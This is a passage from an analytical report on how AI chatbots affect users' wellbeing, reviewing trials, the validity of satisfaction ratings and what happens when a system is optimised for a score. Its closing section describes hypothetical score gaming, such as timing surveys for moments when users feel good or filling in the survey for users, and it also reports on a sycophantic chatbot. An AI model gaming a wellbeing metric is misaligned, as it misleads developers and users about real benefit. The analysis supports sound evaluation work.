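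An equivalence test lets researchers show that an effect is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, they should choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. If the margin is 0.05 points, they test the claim that the true effect is 0.05 or higher and the claim that it is −0.05 or lower. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls between −0.05 and 0.05.

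Three invented trials, again with a standard deviation of 2, show what can happen:

| People per arm | Estimate | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 | No | Not shown |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 60,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would give the same result for the trials with 500 and 30,000 people per arm, although only the larger trial supports the claim that the product makes no important difference. The trial with 60,000 per arm found a real effect, but one inside the equivalence margin. Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as finding an effect. With a margin of 0.05 points and a true effect of zero, researchers need about 27,400 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

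If the only concern is harm, they can test just the lower limit, which takes about 19,800. Similarly, after allowing for the slightly higher dropout in the control group, Allcott and colleagues could rule out that leaving the platforms had worsened any of the outcomes with less certain results by more than 0.025 standard deviations.

Choosing the margin means judging what matters, and that depends on how many people use the system. Few users would notice a difference of 0.05 points, but across 100 million users it adds up to 5 million WELLBYs a year. A margin that is sensible for a small app may therefore be far too wide for a general assistant. Because the test concerns the average, a product could also pass it with a margin of 0.05 while nearly one user in 80 lost 4 points.

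## What trials of AI systems found with broad and narrow measures

Most researchers testing chatbots in trials have measured something narrower than overall life satisfaction, such as how people feel right after a conversation or how lonely they are after a few weeks. A chatbot can improve scores on one of these measures while having no effect on another, or even worsening them. Results also depend on how long researchers wait before asking and what the comparison group did in the meantime.

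### Mood after a conversation

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their current happiness from 0 to 100. In one group, 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4, on randomly chosen topics that included gratitude, regret and a time when they had felt depressed. A comparison group of 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. The people who chatted were happier afterwards than those who journaled (*p* < 0.001), and the difference was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones (standard error 1.6).

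This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, because Heffner and colleagues describe assigning topics at random, but not people. The chatbot users were on average 45 years old and 43% were women, compared with 37 years and 62% among the journal writers, but adjusting for age, gender, education and depression did not remove the result. The journal writers also rated their happiness after only about one minute of writing about a painful memory, while the chatbot users did so after about five minutes of conversation, so their mood had longer to recover. Both groups answered questions about their lives as a whole only at the start, so the study can't show whether the conversations affected life satisfaction.

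Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) measured both mood and a longer-term outcome, loneliness. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: chatting with Sam (a chatbot designed to be a caring friend), texting an unfamiliar first-year student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood afterward than those who journaled. But on day 15, Sam's users were no less lonely than the journal writers. Only the students who had texted another student had become less lonely.

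The university's release gives no effect sizes or confidence intervals. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores, so Sam may have reduced loneliness by an amount too small to detect. One of the researchers points out that the students might have had less to gain from a chatbot than isolated older people, because a university offers many chances to meet people.

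### Loneliness, dependence and satisfaction with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, they measured four narrow outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

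People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (coefficient 0.03, *p* = 0.02), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06, *p* = 0.004). An evaluator who measured only loneliness would therefore rank the two kinds of conversation in the opposite order from one who measured only dependence. Both differences are tiny, less than a tenth of a point on four- or five-point scales.

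Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks across all groups, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

The comparison between text and voice also has a problem with how it handles chatting time. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for that time, people who used either voice were less lonely than those who used text (−0.04 and −0.03). But the voices affected how long people chatted. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for time therefore leaves out any effect that a voice has by keeping people talking. It can also make the groups less alike, because people who talk to a text chatbot for ten minutes may differ from those who talk to an engaging voice for that long.

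OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises these results as "mixed effects on wellbeing". None of the four outcomes was a rating of mood or of life as a whole, so "wellbeing" has a narrower meaning here than in a national survey.

In another trial, a chatbot that made people feel better also left them less satisfied with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks.

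Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the three weeks, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, adjusted *p* = 0.022). The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and did not differ on a measure of affective wellbeing.

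The result needs replication because social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, although the researchers had named it in advance. They also chose dilemmas in which uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as whether to end a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The comparison is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people who used the neutral one were better or worse off than people who used no AI.

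Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their friends by a higher standard after using a chatbot that understands them effortlessly. If so, users' lower ratings could mean either that they enjoyed time with others less or that they rated the same enjoyment against a higher standard. Users spent no less time with others, which fits both explanations. A calibration question, such as asking users to rate a described conversation between two friends, could help tell them apart.

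### Several measures in the same people

When one trial measures mood and another measures loneliness, it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the measures, the chatbots or the users. Two trials involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, reduce this problem.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an AI model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, and participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

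The warmer versions left people's mood 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale than the colder ones (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69), but this effect faded over the month. At the end, the groups' emotional health, estimated from the WHO-5 and a short questionnaire about depression and anxiety, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05). This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial. Even the upper end of the interval is below the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues estimated for leaving Facebook.

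The two results are compatible, because a real improvement in mood after each conversation can contribute almost nothing to how people feel over a fortnight. If someone had five conversations a week and each raised their mood by 2.5 points for an hour, their average mood over the week's 112 or so waking hours would rise by only 0.1 points out of 100. That is too small for a trial of this size to detect with the WHO-5.

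People also reported feeling sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, by 6.0 points out of 100, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5). The emotional health score did not reflect them. Whether these changes matter depends on what people do later, and four weeks is too short to show that.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject of the conversations. People who talked about emotional and personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed UK politics (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). The emotional conversations may not have been harmful, because the people who had them had about the same emotional health as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once (a difference of 0.01, −0.04 to 0.07), while those who discussed politics had better emotional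 health. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

The second trial shows how much the delay can matter. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to seek advice about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers measured wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

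Straight after the conversation, people who had sought advice scored 0.09 lower than the control group, in units of roughly one standard deviation (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). About three quarters of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, so the lack of a lasting difference does not mean that they ignored it. In every group, about 6 to 8% of people had anxiety or depression that became clearly worse.

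Luettgau and colleagues describe the first result as a temporary reduction in wellbeing. They also write that conversations on either kind of subject temporarily raised wellbeing, so people who sought advice may have improved less than the control group rather than getting worse.

Different comparison groups may explain why this result seems to conflict with Heffner and colleagues' finding that talking to an AI about painful subjects made people happier. Heffner and colleagues compared talking about a painful memory with writing about one, whereas Luettgau and colleagues compared talking about a problem with talking about a hobby. Discussing a problem with a chatbot may well feel better than writing about it alone but worse than discussing a hobby.

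The wellbeing score combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, the ONS questions and measures of current mood. Answers to some of these can hardly change in 20 minutes because they cover the past two weeks. The immediate difference probably came mainly from the questions about current feelings. Combining these with questions whose answers change more slowly would make the difference look smaller than on a mood scale alone.

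### Life satisfaction without a control group

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) used the OECD's life satisfaction question to study Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. The study covered 1,284 people who started using Ash between January and June 2026 and answered questions in the app at the start and after four weeks. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.64 for the gain.

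Half a point is a large gain, more than half of the gap between unemployed people and others in Benjamin and colleagues' survey. But the study had no control group, and people often download a mental health app when they are having an unusually bad time. Many would feel better a month later without the app, a pattern called regression to the mean.

We can roughly estimate how large this could be. Van Swearingen and colleagues give 6.7 as the average life satisfaction across countries, so Ash's users started 1.74 points below it. We can assume that they signed up only because their scores were low that day, and that scores a month apart correlate at 0.59, as scores two weeks apart did in Krueger and Schkade's Texas study. We would then expect the gap to shrink to 1.03 points, which is a rise of 0.71 points in average life satisfaction without any treatment. The assumption about why users signed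 up is extreme, because some had probably been dissatisfied for years, but even a weaker version could explain much of the gain.

The sample also included only people who answered the second questionnaire. They were more active than typical Ash users, and people who found the app useless had less reason to open it and answer. All four researchers had financial ties to the company that makes Ash. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute the improvement to the app, and say that studying people without a control group let them observe ordinary use. But researchers can run randomised trials of such products. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing chatbot app, with college students.

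Among Ash's users, narrower measures did not always change more than life satisfaction. Sleep quality improved by 0.26 standard deviations and satisfaction with relationships by 0.25, compared with 0.20 for life satisfaction. The number of days people left home, which is narrower still, rose by 0.14.

### Why surveys of companion users disagree

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a cross-sectional survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The researchers questioned them once and compared those who used the service in different ways. They combined one question each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging into a single wellbeing score.

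In the survey, people who used the service mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than those who used it mainly for other purposes (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). But people who used it more intensively, for any purpose, had higher wellbeing (0.27, 0.19 to 0.35).

The first result could arise even if companionship with a chatbot helps people. For example, it might raise life satisfaction by 0.2 points for everyone who seeks it. If those people would have averaged 5.5 without it, and other users average 7, the companionship users would average 5.7 in a survey, 1.3 points below the others. Someone might take that gap as a sign that chatbots had made them unhappy.

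The survey contains evidence of this kind of selection. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. In a model that included the size of people's social networks but left out how intensively they used the service, the coefficient was only −0.22. Three of the six questions in the wellbeing score are about loneliness, support and belonging, so anyone who turns to a chatbot because they are lonely will have a lower score from the outset. Zhang and colleagues recognise that low wellbeing may lead people to seek companionship, as well as result from it.

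The positive result for intensive use may come partly from how people answer surveys. Zhang and colleagues adapted their measure of intensity from a scale about Facebook, and a high score reflects things like pride in using chatbots as well as frequent use. As in Anthropic's survey, a habit of choosing high numbers could make two such ratings correlate. The positive association disappeared in an analysis of chat histories donated by 237 users (−0.08, −0.27 to 0.12).

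Findings from other studies differ just as much on how wellbeing relates to the amount of use. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier than people who had started out equally lonely but used it less. Among Ash's users, each additional day of use was associated with life satisfaction 0.027 points higher after four weeks (0.013 to 0.042). Anthropic found almost no relation between wellbeing and time spent on Claude.

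None of these researchers randomly assigned how much people used the chatbot, so the associations do not show how more use would affect a given person. People who feel that a mental health app is helping may keep opening it, and people who are becoming lonelier may talk to ChatGPT for longer. The association can therefore be positive or negative depending on the product and its users, even if the amount of use has no effect.

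### Breadth and delay together

The table lists the main results from the narrowest measure to the broadest. A positive number means a higher score on that row's measure, so for loneliness a positive number is a bad result.

| Measure | When people answered | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness now | Straight after | AI conversation or journaling (Heffner and colleagues) | Higher with AI, *p* < 0.001 |
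| Negative mood | Daily, for two weeks | Chatbot or journaling (UBC) | Lower with the chatbot |
| Mood now | Straight after, for four weeks | Warm or cold AI (Kirk and colleagues) | +2.53 out of 100 (1.37 to 3.69) |
| Loneliness | Two weeks | Chatbot or journaling (UBC) | None found |
| Social satisfaction | Over three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | −0.20 SD, *p* = 0.022 |
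| Loneliness | Four weeks | Personal or open-ended topics (Fang and colleagues) | +0.03, *p* = 0.02 |
| Emotional health | Four weeks | Warm or cold AI (Kirk and colleagues) | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Ten questionnaires combined | Straight after | Advice or hobby chat (Luettgau and colleagues) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Ten questionnaires combined | Two to three weeks | Advice or hobby chat (Luettgau and colleagues) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
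| Six questions combined | One survey | Companionship or other main use (Zhang and colleagues) | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Life satisfaction | Four weeks | Before and after Ash, no control group (Van Swearingen and colleagues) | +0.50 out of 10 (0.36 to 0.64) |

In most of these studies, researchers asked about mood within minutes and about broader outcomes after weeks, so a smaller effect on the broader measure could come from its breadth or from the delay. Only Luettgau and colleagues used the same combined score at both times, and the difference faded even though the measure had not changed. A trial could separate breadth from delay by asking about mood, one part of life and life as a whole each time, including at random moments when people have not just used the chatbot.

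The only result for life satisfaction on its own comes from the study without a control group. It is also the most favourable of the longer-term results, but that is probably due more to the missing control group than to the life satisfaction question.

Narrow measures can detect effects that a rating of overall life satisfaction would dilute. If satisfaction with social interactions made up a fifth of life satisfaction, the effect of 0.20 standard deviations that Ibrahim and colleagues found would be only about 0.04 on the broader measure. Narrow measures can also show how a product works. The UBC students' answers suggest that a chatbot can ease a bad mood but lack whatever made texting another student reduce loneliness.

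A narrow measure misses changes in the parts of a person's life it doesn't cover. Researchers could ask about several parts of life, but they would still have to decide how much each should count. When people rate their life as a whole, they do that weighing themselves, however roughly.

Evaluators can use narrow and broad questions for different purposes. The main outcome should be narrow enough to detect the benefit a product promises or the harm it most plausibly causes, and evaluators should measure it on the first day and again weeks later. Asking every group about life satisfaction as well takes a few more seconds. With 1,000 people per group, this broader question would probably miss a realistic benefit, but it could reveal an unexpected loss of a quarter of a point.

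## What self-reported feelings predict

A drop in life satisfaction is a reason to worry about a product only if the ratings reflect something real in people's lives. Researchers can't check a rating against a person's actual wellbeing, because satisfaction has no unit and only the person can report it, but they can check what people do afterwards. If people who rate their jobs low leave them more often than people who rate them high, the ratings can't be random. This is a test of what psychologists call predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict later behaviour or outcomes.

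Brain scans are less useful than counts of how many people leave their jobs for checking whether reports of happiness mean something. Researchers have to assume that the reports mean something before they can link happiness to a part of the brain, but they can count departures without assuming this.

### Leaving homes, partners and jobs

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with roughly 700,000 observations from annual surveys that follow the same people in Germany (1984 to 2018), the UK (1996 to 2020) and Australia (2001 to 2020). Respondents rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in the UK. Kaiser and Oswald checked whether, by the following year, each person had moved home, separated from their partner, changed jobs or been to hospital.

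They call these "get-me-out-of-here" actions, because leaving something is a fairly clear sign of unhappiness with it. Hospital visits fit the description least well, since a doctor or relative often decides on them.

In every country, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to take each of the four actions. The pattern was almost the same when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person only with themselves in other years and adjusted for changes in income, marriage, children and other circumstances. So the pattern doesn't exist only because some people always complain more and move more.

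The relationship was also close to a straight line, so each extra point of satisfaction went with a similar fall in the chance of leaving. Separation from a partner was the main exception. The lines did curve somewhat, with the chance of leaving falling faster at the bottom of the scale than at the top, but a straight line fitted reasonably well in the range where most people answered (7 to 10 in Germany and Australia, and 4 to 7 in the UK).

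Kaiser and Oswald then compared two statistical models, one using a single satisfaction score and the other using social and economic facts, including household income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table shows the percentage of the variation in each action that each model explained, with the satisfaction model first.

| Later action | Germany | UK | Australia |
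|---|---|---|---|
| Moving home | 9.1 / 8.9 | 17.7 / 17.3 | 19.5 / 22.0 |
| Separating | 15.4 / 15.1 | 19.2 / 18.0 | 19.3 / 19.1 |
| Changing jobs | 10.3 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 20.0 / 18.6 |
| Going to hospital | 13.5 / 13.2 | 16.2 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 12.9 |

The satisfaction score did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often by very little. Both models also included each person's usual tendency to take the action, their age and the year of the survey, so the percentages don't measure how much the score explains by itself, and only the difference between them is informative.

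The comparison also favours satisfaction in two ways. Once a model allows for each person's usual behaviour, characteristics such as education and region can improve its predictions only when they change, which is rare, whereas satisfaction changes every year. People can also consider damp, noise and rent when rating their satisfaction with their home, and none of these was among the social and economic facts. The result shows that a single question can capture a lot of useful information, but a detailed inspection of the home might have predicted moves even better.

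Some of this predictive power may also be less impressive than it sounds, because the scores may partly reflect decisions people have already made. For example, someone who rates their relationship a 2 may already have decided to end it.

Neither model comes close to predicting what a particular person will do, but this weakness is not unique to questions about feelings. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) covers 484 outcomes in a long-running survey of families and reports poor predictions even with machine learning.

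### Job satisfaction and quitting

Economists have studied the link between job satisfaction and quitting since Richard Freeman's work on American data in 1978. In *What really matters in a job?*, Clark (2001) used seven years of British panel data and found that job satisfaction strongly predicted quitting, even among people with similar wages, hours and jobs. Satisfaction with job security and with pay predicted quitting best, ahead of satisfaction with the work itself. In *Job Satisfaction, Wage Changes and Quits*, Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey (1998) found that dissatisfied German workers were also more likely to quit.

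Clark also tested whether union members' complaints are genuine, and found that dissatisfied members were as likely to quit as dissatisfied non-members. If members reported dissatisfaction out of habit, or because complaining helps in negotiations with an employer, they should have been less likely to quit.

A worker's latest rating of their job is not the best predictor of whether they will quit. In laboratory experiments, Kahneman and others found that people choose which painful experience to repeat largely by how each felt at its worst and at its end. Clark and Georgellis (2006), in *Kahneman meets the Quitters*, looked for a similar pattern in more than 22,000 periods of employment in Britain and West Germany, about 3,600 of which ended with the worker quitting.

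Clark and Georgellis compared several ways of using people's yearly job ratings to predict whether they would quit. The average of the best and latest ratings predicted quitting most accurately in Britain, and the average of the worst and latest did so in Germany. For someone who rated their job 5, 4, 6, 3 and 5 in successive years, those averages are 5.5 and 4, while the latest rating is 5 and the average of all five is 4.6. The measures are closely related, so chance may have helped decide which came first in each country. But the latest rating alone did clearly worse in both countries, which suggests that people rate how their job feels now and take more of its history into account when they decide whether to leave.

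Whether people leave a job also depends on their alternatives. In two surveys of 7,500 American workers in 2023 and 2024, *It's Not You, It's the Market* found that dissatisfied workers were more likely to be thinking of quitting, but how much more likely depended on how good they believed most other people's working lives were. The surveys measured intentions, and many people who think about quitting never do.

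All of this evidence concerns satisfaction with one part of life, whereas national surveys and the Cantril ladder ask about life as a whole. Maike Luhmann and colleagues did follow people for five years and find that life satisfaction predicted later divorce and unemployment, according to a summary in *Non-suicidal self-injury in Chinese adolescents*. We still expect life satisfaction to predict quitting less well than job satisfaction does. *Do all job changes increase wellbeing?* (2025), a study of British panel data, found that changing jobs went with large swings in job satisfaction but smaller ones in life satisfaction.

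### Votes and choices

George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020) studied four decades of elections in Europe and found that governing parties won more votes when their country's average life satisfaction was higher. Life satisfaction explained more of the variation in their vote share than the usual economic indicators did. This relationship can hold even if Danes and Italians use the scale differently, as long as people in each country use it the same way from one election to the next. The finding is therefore better evidence for tracking a country's average over time than for ranking countries.

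People's choices can also show whether wellbeing is what they want. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them higher wellbeing. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but allowed only six.

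People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but some would take the better-paid of two jobs even though they expected to be happier in the other. Purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain choices that expected wellbeing did not.

These choices were hypothetical, and people may have wanted to appear consistent. A later study by the same researchers looked at a real decision, young doctors' rankings of the hospitals where they might train. Kaiser and Oswald report that these rankings correlated with how happy the doctors expected to be at each hospital. Both studies asked people to forecast their wellbeing, so they show that people care a great deal about it, but not that their later ratings of it are accurate.

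### Happiness and mortality

Many long-term studies have found that happier people live longer. The review *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* describes one that followed 3,124 Germans aged 40 to 85 for 14 years. Each additional unit of positive feeling was associated with a 19% lower risk of death, after adjusting for social background, medical conditions, distress and life satisfaction. When the researchers also adjusted for physical activity and how people rated their own health, the difference fell to 12%, with a confidence interval from 24% lower risk to 2% higher.

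Illness could explain such results, because it can cause both unhappiness and death. *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016) examined this using the Million Women Study, which recruited British women through the national breast screening programmes. The women reported how often they felt happy and were followed for about ten years. The main analysis excluded everyone who already had heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease or cancer. Of the remaining 719,671 women, 31,531 died.

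The next table compares the death rate of unhappy women with that of women who were happy most of the time. A ratio of 1 means the rates were equal.

| Adjusted for | Ratio of death rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.29 (1.25–1.33) |
| Age and personal characteristics, such as deprivation, smoking and exercise | 1.14 (1.11–1.18) |
| Age and self-rated health | 1.02 (0.98–1.05) |
| All of these and treatment for common illnesses | 0.98 (0.94–1.01) |

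Liu and colleagues conclude that happiness has no material direct effect on mortality. Their single question about happiness, which critics have objected to, was precise enough to detect a 29% difference in mortality before adjustment. When about 10,000 of the women in the study answered it again a year later, only 2% of those who had been happy most of the time counted as unhappy.

A better objection is that the adjustments may have removed a real effect. If years of unhappiness had damaged some women's health before the study began, adjusting for their health would hide that effect. Unhappy people may also rate their health as worse than it is, so the adjustment may have corrected for more illness than they had. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why, among women in fair or poor health, the unhappy ones were slightly less likely to die.

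Song, Tay and colleagues (2023) faced a similar difficulty in *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, a study of 6,073 people aged 55 or over in Singapore. Each step up a five-point happiness scale went with a 15% lower death rate. Adjusting for psychological health reduced the difference to 6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and adjusting for all the study's control variables removed it. But the measure of psychological health included depression, which affected about two thirds of the people who called themselves "fairly sad" and 3% of the "very happy", so adjusting for it removes much of what a happiness question measures. Song and colleagues themselves say that happiness cannot be separated from wider psychological wellbeing.

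An earlier study of 4,478 Singaporeans found that happier people had lower mortality even after adjustments similar to those in the Million Women Study, and a meta-analysis found that wellbeing protected men more than women. The Million Women Study is strong evidence that being happier did not lower mortality over the next ten years among middle-aged women of similar health, but it does not rule out effects on men or over a lifetime.

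Unhappiness may also predict deaths from suicide and injury differently from deaths caused by disease. *Unhappiness and mortality*, a study of a Thai cohort, cites Finnish research in which unhappiness was associated with about seven times the risk of intentional injury, including suicide, over 20 years.

A company claiming that its chatbot lengthens users' lives by making them happier would need evidence that happiness prolongs life, and the adjusted results give little support for that. A happiness question can have predictive validity without such evidence. If ill people report being unhappy and then die sooner, their answers contained information about their lives, whether or not unhappiness contributed to their deaths. Liu and colleagues cite the link between unhappiness and mortality, before adjusting for health, as one sign that their question was valid.

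### From prediction to measurement

Kaiser and Oswald go further and suggest that people have a reliable numerical scale for their feelings and can communicate it. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, call this conclusion "unwarranted", because a number can predict things without measuring anything. They imagine a survey on how many Beach Boys records people have bought. The answers would predict arthritis and heart disease, since the band's fans tend to be old, but nobody would call the number of records a measure of health.

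The record count would probably fail Kaiser and Oswald's test, which adjusts for age and compares people with themselves in other years. Disliking a job is also an obvious reason to leave it, while there is no obvious reason why buying a record would damage someone's joints. The example therefore does little to weaken the claim that satisfaction scores carry information about satisfaction, but it does more to weaken the claim that they form a scale with equal steps.

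The straight line between scores and actions shows that steps on the scale represent equal differences in satisfaction only if behaviour changes by the same amount for each unit of satisfaction. Suppose a person's real satisfaction *w* runs from 0 to 10 and they report *r* = √(10*w*). Someone who reports a 5 then has only a quarter of the satisfaction of someone who reports a 10. If the chance of quitting is 30% minus 2 percentage points × √(10*w*), it falls by exactly 2 points for each point of the reported score, so the graph is straight even though the scale is badly uneven. The slider and height tests that Kaiser and Lepinteur used are better evidence on spacing because they don't depend on how people behave.

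Prediction also does not show that one person's 7 equals another's. In a hypothetical example, workers in two equally large groups have a 30% chance of quitting within a year, minus 3 percentage points for each point of real satisfaction. Group A reports its satisfaction exactly, and group B adds 2 points, so a reported 7 in group B corresponds to a real satisfaction of 5.

| Real satisfaction | Chance of quitting | Group A reports | Group B reports |
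|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 15% | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 9% | 7 | 9 |

Within each group, the scores perfectly predict the chance of quitting, which falls by 3 percentage points with each extra point. If a third of each group is at each satisfaction level, B's average score is 7 and A's is 5, although the groups are equally satisfied and equally likely to quit. A researcher who combined the groups would still find that the chance of quitting fell by about 2.2 percentage points with each extra point, and might never notice that the groups use the scale differently.

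Comparing people only with themselves would not help, because it removes B's extra 2 points before the analysis begins. Kaiser and Oswald's within-person results are therefore compatible with large, lasting differences in how high people place their answers on the scale.

In a separate analysis of each group, 15% of the people who answer 7 would quit in group B, compared with 9% in group A. Two explanations would produce the same data. B may use higher numbers for the same satisfaction, or B may really be more satisfied but have better jobs to go to, which raise its chance of quitting by 6 percentage points at every level of satisfaction. The finding about union members has the same limitation, since it shows that members and non-members use the scale alike only if leaving is equally easy for both.

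Comparisons between countries are harder still. Australians in Kaiser and Oswald's data were more satisfied with their homes than Germans, yet about 10% of them moved each year, compared with 2.4% in Germany. Part of that gap arises because the German data include only moves by the head of the household. Housing markets also differ, so moving rates cannot show whether Australians are really more satisfied. Kaiser says in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* that he and Oswald do not know whether their results would hold in poorer countries, or whether the link between satisfaction and action differs by gender or age.

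Large studies of quitting and divorce also don't show that a scale can detect the effect of a small intervention, because they rely on differences of several points between people, or between good and bad years. If an AI assistant raised job satisfaction by 0.05 points in the invented workforce, the chance of quitting would fall from 15% to 14.85%. A trial that counted resignations would need about 890,000 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that fall, while one that surveyed job satisfaction would need about 25,000 to detect the 0.05-point rise, if scores have a standard deviation of 2.

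Even a large rise in scores might not reduce resignations as much as past data suggest. In the panels, people's ratings changed with events in their lives, and nobody was trying to raise the ratings. An assistant could make a tedious job feel better for the hour before the survey without removing any reason to quit. The link between scores and quitting could weaken further if developers trained the assistant to raise the score.

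## What happens when a system is optimised for the score

In the panel surveys that link satisfaction ratings to quitting and divorce, nobody was trying to raise the ratings. A system trained to raise them may do so in ways that have little to do with how people's lives are going. The score then fails as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system increases in place of what people want.

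To see why, split a reported score into two parts:

*r* = *w* + *m*

Here *w* is wellbeing and *m* is the reporting component, which covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a person's habits with the scale, their mood at that moment, and when and how the question reaches them. An action by the system can change both parts, so

Δ*r* = Δ*w* + Δ*m*

Suppose the system can take one of two actions, with these average effects on a 0 to 10 scale:

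| Action | Wellbeing | Reporting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| B | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.15 |

A system that maximises the score picks B. If the effects last a year across a million users, the survey will show a gain of 150,000 WELLBYs from B, but the true gain will be 20,000. A would have produced 100,000.

Researchers who only observe a population can tolerate a large *m*, as long as it stays the same or varies for reasons unrelated to what they are studying. Optimisation breaks that condition, because a system that chooses actions by their effect on the score will favour actions that raise *m*.

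A score that tracks wellbeing reasonably well can still lose much of its value when a system is optimised for it. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 small changes to a product. Their effects on wellbeing are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 points, and their effects on how people report wellbeing are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The effects on the score and on wellbeing then correlate at 0.6. On average, the change with the best score will raise it by about 0.16 points, but wellbeing will rise by only about 0.06. The best change for wellbeing would have raised it by about 0.10.

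Wellbeing still rises in this example. The outcome can be much worse if a few of the available actions have huge effects on reporting. Raising a population's life satisfaction by even 0.1 points is hard, whereas an assistant that filled in the survey on its users' behalf could report a 10 for everyone. The more actions a system can try, the more likely it is to find one like this.

Repeating the trial would expose a version that won by luck, but it doesn't solve the problem because B would score 0.15 again.

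Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, holds that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) applies the law to the estimated links between people's circumstances and their happiness. The link between job satisfaction and quitting could collapse in the same way.

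### Five ways to raise a score

An assistant that can see a user's calendar could raise its wellbeing scores by asking on a Saturday, or just after it has solved a problem for the user. Asking on a weekend would improve answers about happiness and anxiety more than life evaluations, because weekends improve reported feelings but hardly change ladder ratings. The effects of timing are well documented, but a system that exploits them is still hypothetical.

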